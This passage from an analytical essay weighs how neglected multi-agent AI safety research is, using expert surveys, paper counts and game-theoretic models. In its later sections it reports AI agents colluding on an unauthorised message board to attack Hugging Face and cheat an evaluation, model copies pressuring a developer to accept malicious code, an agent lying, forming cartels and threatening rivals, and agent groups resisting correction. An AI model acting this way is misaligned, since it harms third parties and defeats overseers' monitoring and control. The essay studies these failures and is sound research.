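His scores also depend on how he defines neglect. Human-robot interaction is an established field, but he gives it a 4 for 2020 because he would like most AI researchers to move into it. He would have given it a 3 if neglect meant that a field was small.

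Critch also thinks robustness has never been very neglected because companies need it to sell products, and that preference learning has benefited from advertisers' interest in what people want. His neglect scores therefore account for work outside AI safety, which a count of safety papers leaves out. He expected that MARL would no longer be neglected by 2030, but that it was unlikely to become more focused on society.

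### The 2025 survey of experts

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked a larger group about narrower topics. They worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which also produced the count of company papers. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate them, of whom 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, then said how far they agreed with two statements about each sub-area, on a scale from 1 to 5:

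- **Importance:** solving its core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning over 100 deaths or over $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of additional investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 sub-areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. The first six rows below are from the category "Multi-agent interactions", and the last three are from "Cooperative AI and mechanism design".

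| Sub-area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 |
| Safety and emergent abilities | 11 | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 |
| Transparency and communication protocols | 16 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 |
| Collusion and collective behaviour | 17 | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 |
| Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 18 | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 |
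| Incentives between agents and automated mechanism design | 56 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| Human-AI collaboration | 57 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 11.20 |
| Mechanism design and communication among agents | 64 | 2.80 | 3.50 | 9.80 |

The experts rated multi-agent interactions highly, placing every sub-area in the top 30. All five sub-areas on the science of AI evaluation rank in the top 25. O'Brien and colleagues mistakenly write that only one other category had every sub-area in the top 30. They had in mind evaluations for specific dangers, but one of its sub-areas received too few ratings to rank.

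The cooperative AI topics scored much lower, mostly on importance, where they average 3.0 against 4.4 for multi-agent interactions. These topics include contracts between agents, norm enforcement, and incentives to cooperate, which are close to what Dafoe and colleagues considered underprioritised in 2020. The survey therefore supports work on multi-agent dangers more than it supports the original case for cooperative AI. The wording of the importance question may explain part of the gap, since it covered only severe harm and not the benefits of cooperation.

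Each score in the table comes from only four to seven people. If one of the four people who rated the tractability of transparency and communication protocols had scored it two points lower, the topic would have fallen from 16th to joint 27th. Different people also rated different categories, so a 4.4 from multi-agent researchers may not mean the same as a 4.4 from security engineers. Respondents may have favoured their own fields, but that applies to every category and doesn't clearly help multi-agent work.

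The promise scores would make poor weights in the model because a topic's share of the points depends mainly on how many sub-areas it is divided into. O'Brien and colleagues divided multi-agent interactions into six sub-areas, which together have 10.1% of all the points in the ranking. That share would suggest severe neglect, but if they had listed the topic as one sub-area with the same average score, it would have 1.8% of the points, almost exactly its share in the tracker. To measure weights, a survey would have to ask people to divide a fixed budget among all the areas.

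The survey also didn't ask how much effort each sub-area already receives. O'Brien and colleagues recommend funding multi-agent testbeds and other work they call "undercapitalized relative to risk", but the ratings can't show that this work is undercapitalized. The tractability question comes closest because it is about additional money. Multi-agent interactions averaged about 4 on that question, so the experts mostly agreed that $10 million more would help. The 2026 funding call offers up to the same amount, also for projects of up to two years, so it should provide some evidence on whether they were right.

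### How much outside work counts

Researchers outside AI safety have studied groups of agents for decades. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) describes the security problems of interacting agents as "understudied" and the research on them as fragmented across fields including multi-agent learning, game theory, cybersecurity and distributed systems. Fragmentation makes a topic look small in every field, and it also means that people who need a result may not know it exists.

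The conference tracker has 53,466 papers outside the safety class but doesn't sort them by topic, so any count of those on multi-agent problems is an assumption. Whether this outside work removes the neglect depends on how many of these papers are as useful as a multi-agent safety paper.

If multi-agent safety has a weight of 5%, there should be 2,283 × 5 ÷ 95 ≈ 120 multi-agent papers alongside the 2,283 other safety papers. The tracker has 45, so work outside it would have to supply the equivalent of another 75.

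| Assumed multi-agent share of papers outside the safety class | Papers | Fraction that must transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 267 | 28% |
| 1% | 535 | 14% |
| 2% | 1,069 | 7% |
| 5% | 2,673 | 3% |

These percentages are fairly low, and the table leaves out economics journals and specialist conferences, which publish much of the work on game theory. So anyone who believes multi-agent safety is neglected must either use a weight well above 5% or think that very little outside work transfers. The amount that transfers probably differs a lot between MARL, game theory and research on language-model agents.

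Critch thinks the most interesting multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) research trains agents separately, gives them competing objectives and lets them communicate, because AI systems from different institutions will probably interact in this way. Research on agents that train together for a shared reward is less relevant to conflicts between companies. He lists 14 MARL papers as worth learning from, and none of their titles mentions safety or harm. He also warns that advances in MARL may help machines cooperate with each other in ways that exclude people. Some of this literature may therefore make AI less safe.

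Ideas from economics, including game theory, seem to transfer better, because a theorem about two bargainers applies whether they are people or programs. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2020 article on algorithmic pricing from the *American Economic Review* as an example of research on collusion, and a 2015 survey of how groups of learning agents evolve as an example of research on network effects. But classical game theory usually takes the players' goals and options as given. It can explain why two purchasing agents might deadlock, but researchers still have to find out what language models do in that situation.

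Developers want teams of language-model agents to finish long tasks, so they study how to divide work and pass on information. This research should help with miscoordination within one company's team, but it may make collusion worse. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, OpenAI believes that training models to work as subordinates of another agent was an important reason its agents deferred to one another during the attack on Hugging Face.

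The simple example ignored outside work that benefits the rest of AI safety. Companies train their models to follow instructions because customers want that, and ordinary security research also protects AI systems. If multi-agent safety gets 6 units of outside work and everything else gets 50, the relative value of another unit in multi-agent safety rises from 0.64 to 0.97. A fair comparison has to count outside work in both areas, and no study seems to have done so.

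### Whether aligned agents would cooperate anyway

Some people doubt that multi-agent safety needs much separate work, because they think solving single-agent alignment would solve most multi-agent problems or at least provide the tools to solve them. On this view, capable agents that reliably do what their principals want should be able to find a deal if both principals would gain from one. People could also ask loyal AI systems to draft treaties, detect collusion or improve the institutions that already handle conflict.

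In a *delegation game*, each principal hands its decisions to an agent, and the agents' choices determine what all the principals get. These games show what alignment can and can't achieve. For example, the two purchasing agents might bargain over a joint discount worth $100,000, where each agent can accept an equal split or demand $70,000.

| | Agent B accepts | Agent B demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A accepts** | $50,000 each | A gets $30,000, B gets $70,000 |
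| **Agent A demands** | A gets $70,000, B gets $30,000 | Nothing for either |

Each agent is perfectly aligned with its company's goals. But if each predicts that the other will give in, both demand $70,000 and the companies lose the whole discount.

Conversely, cooperation can succeed even when alignment fails. For example, two agents that both care only about price could cooperate perfectly and get an excellent deal on tubing that cracks.

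Cooperation and alignment don't guarantee the best result for the principals as a group. The agents must also give the principals' interests appropriate weight, a condition called *calibration*. Two aligned agents could agree on a plan that saves one company $1,000 but costs the other an opportunity worth $50,000, because their method of compromise gives far more weight to the first company's interests. Even if no other plan is better for both companies, the total benefit is much lower than it could be.

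The principals' total loss, compared with the best possible outcome, has an upper limit made up of three parts:

loss ≤ cooperation failure + misalignment + miscalibration.

Each part can be large or small regardless of the others, so neither eliminating misalignment nor working on cooperation can guarantee a good outcome.

The mathematics proves that aligned agents can fail, but doesn't show that they often will. Capable agents might usually avoid the bad outcome by talking, sharing information or signing a contract. They might also become better at making threats that they can't take back, which would make deadlock more likely. The formal model is also simple, with one agent per principal, a fixed set of participants and no actions by the principals themselves. So it refutes the claim that alignment is sufficient, but it doesn't establish how much weight cooperation deserves.

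In a 2026 experiment, Shen and colleagues gave 12 tasks to individual models and to teams of models in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software company. The models were aligned when they worked alone. The teams produced solutions that were more useful to the business than those of single models, but their behavior was also more misaligned.

This is evidence against the idea that a team of safe agents is always safe. The teams cooperated well enough to outperform individuals, so the result doesn't show that aligned agents fail to cooperate. Each company in the experiment was a single organisation, so the result has little bearing on bargaining between principals with different interests. Twelve tasks in two settings are too few to show how common the problem is.

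Theoretical work also supports this conclusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can resist correction from people even if each agent accepts it individually.

The argument that aligned AI could help people write treaties is still a good one. It gives single-agent alignment research extra weight, because part of that research's value comes through better cooperation. Critch worries that progress in alignment lets companies deploy powerful systems sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on rules. Whether he is right depends on how companies decide when to release a system. If they release it as soon as it is reliable enough, alignment research mostly brings the release forward. If they weigh reliability against speed and cost, some of the progress makes the released system safer.

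### Whether companies will solve it for profit

Companies have a motive to fix the problems their customers notice, but it is much weaker when those problems harm somebody else. The German petrol stations profited from their software's apparent collusion, so neither they nor their supplier had a commercial reason to stop it.

A case from Anthropic is evidence both for and against neglect. The company trained a version of Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anthropic blamed this training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left the training out for Opus 4.8. Commercially useful training seems to have created the problem, but Anthropic found it through its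 own testing and fixed it.

However, developers can only fix problems they test for. The Cooperative AI Foundation writes that the reports companies publish with new models include only one multi-agent evaluation, Vending Bench Arena, apart from some basic ones for Anthropic's Opus 5.

Competition between companies might also protect users directly. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who can consult several AI models, none of which is well aligned with her. Its basic framework comes from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics about how an informed party chooses what to reveal to a decision-maker.

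Suppose a doctor consults two models from rival drug companies. Each model scores a treatment by the patient's benefit, plus one point if the treatment uses its own company's drug. If every treatment uses exactly one of the two drugs, the average of the two scores is the patient's benefit plus half a point, and the half point doesn't affect which treatment is best because every treatment gets it. The doctor's goals are therefore a mixture of the models' goals, although neither model shares them.

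Collina and colleagues prove that when some mixture of the models' goals comes close to the user's, competition among the models can give her nearly the same result as one perfectly aligned model. In one version, she tests all the models and uses only the one that serves her best, so the companies behind them compete to be chosen. This version needs no further assumptions about the information available to the user and the models.

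They also tested how easily a suitable mixture arises. They asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, first using a handwritten prompt that stood in for a human's values, then using up to 100 rephrasings of it that stood in for imperfectly aligned AI systems. The best mixture of these systems was much closer to the "human" than any individual system. A similar experiment with film ratings had the same result.

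Adding systems can reduce the harm from misalignment, which is a reason to give some multi-agent problems less weight. But this works only if the models' biases cancel out. If every model encourages users to spend more time talking to it, no mixture of models removes that bias. The proofs also assume that each model chooses its own strategy, so they don't cover collusion. And the result applies to a user who receives advice, whereas the petrol stations' customers had no say in how the pricing algorithms dealt with each other.

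### What the 2026 incidents add

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The Cooperative AI Foundation considers this one of three major incidents with an important multi-agent element. In another, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories during testing while pressuring a volunteer developer to accept malicious code. The third was a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group used Claude to split its operation into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to other copies of Claude.

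It is debatable how far the Hugging Face attack was a multi-agent failure. It may have happened because OpenAI ran many copies of a model that was willing to cheat on its evaluation, in which case better single-agent alignment would have prevented it. Alternatively, contact between the agents may have made their behaviour worse.

There is evidence for both. The agents used attack methods that others had shared, and one cited its peers' example. OpenAI cleared the message board once without recognising what it was, and the agents set it up again. But the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and used models that were less likely to refuse cyberattacks.

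The most useful missing figure is how many agents would have attacked without the message board. About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) attacked. If half of the 1,200 would have done so alone, contact between agents accounts for about 100 of the attackers. If only 5% would have, it accounts for about 640. An experiment could estimate this by giving some groups of agents a message board and keeping others isolated.

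Even the attackers' goal is uncertain. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, while the Cooperative AI Foundation says they wanted the answers. Both goals are modest compared with permanently taking over a company's computers. The goal bears on the foundation's argument that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, since an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help and has more reason to recruit others. The foundation calls the evidence from this attack mixed.

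A stronger lesson is that copies of a model can fail together. Critch calculates that if AI systems perform a million operations that could each cause a disaster, every operation must be about 99.99994% safe for a 55% chance of avoiding one. This assumes independent failures, but copies of one model share the same flaws and often the same working environment, so their failures may come in clusters. Disasters would then be less frequent than the calculation implies, but each could involve hundreds of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore recommends always using a different model to monitor a group of agents, ideally one from a different family.

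These incidents bear on the importance of multi-agent safety but don't directly change its share. If they persuade someone to raise the weight from 5% to 10%, the next unit of effort in multi-agent safety becomes 5.4 times as valuable as one elsewhere, up from 2.6 times, while the share is still 2%. The share may rise later if researchers respond by writing more papers.

The incidents should raise the weight by less than they might seem to. The Cooperative AI Foundation exists to promote this kind of research, so the incidents it selected aren't a random sample. The attack on Hugging Face is also a reason to do more work on cheating, monitoring and security in individual models. Because the weights add up to 1, the weight of multi-agent safety rises only if the incidents strengthen the case for it more than the case for everything else.

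In all three cases, the agents that worked together were copies of one developer's models and didn't represent principals with conflicting aims. This strengthens the argument for studying how groups of similar agents fail, which the middle rule covers, but gives much less support to work on bargaining and commitment between rival companies' agents.
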